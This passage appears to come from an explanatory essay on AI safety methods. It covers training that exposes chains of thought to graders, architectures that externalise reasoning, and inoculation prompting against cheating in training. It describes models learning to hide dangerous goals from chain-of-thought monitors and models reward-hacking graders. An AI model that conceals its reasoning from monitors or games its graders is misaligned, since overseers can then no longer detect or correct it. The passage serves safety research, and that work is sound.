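Companies have also struggled to follow the policy. Redwood Research reports that graders could see the chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, it would be marked down in 15 of every million training episodes. That is too few to change OpenAI's general measure of monitorability, but over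 a long run it might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood's reviewer put the chance of this at around 3%. OpenAI has since built a system that automatically detects when graders can see chains of thought.

The policy also matters more to some companies than others. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on being able to monitor chains of thought, so protecting them wasn't a top priority.

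### Keeping reasoning out of the activations

None of these methods helps much if a model does its important reasoning before it writes anything. Developers could choose architectures that limit such reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. In the earlier example of a problem with 400 dependent steps, cutting each pass from 40 layers to 20 would raise the minimum number of tokens before the answer from nine to nineteen.

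The model would write more and could be slower. It would also keep its full depth for difficult tokens, which may be where an inspector most wants to see the reasoning. The proposal is at an early stage, and its designers were still looking for collaborators. Commercial development may be moving in the opposite direction, since GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model.

### Changing what cheating means in training

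The remaining method, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions but not the reward. During training, developers include a sentence that permits cheating, and they leave it out when people use the model.

When the prompt includes the sentence, cheating is closer to following instructions than to breaking rules. This may be why cheating spread much less in the trials by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny. The UK AI Security Institute's attempt was inconclusive. Anthropic has reported using the method in training Claude.

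By the same reasoning, the worst approach would be to forbid cheating and then accidentally reward it, as happened when Golechha and colleagues asked models not to exploit flaws. Each rewarded exploit then also trains the model to disobey. Developers who can't detect all cheating may therefore do less harm by permitting it in advance.

The drawback is that the model still learns to cheat. It might cheat when a user's prompt resembles the permissive ones in training, or whenever the habit is strong enough. Preventing the cheating is better when developers can do it.

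Permission to cheat may also fail to stop a model from learning to work out what a grader rewards, since that skill earns the same reward with or without permission. Researchers could test this with the synthetic documents that Højmark and colleagues used. They would train one model with permission to cheat and another without it, then use the documents to give copies of each model conflicting beliefs about what the grader prefers. If those beliefs changed both models' choices equally, inoculation would have kept the first model from taking on a bad character without making it less inclined to pursue reward.
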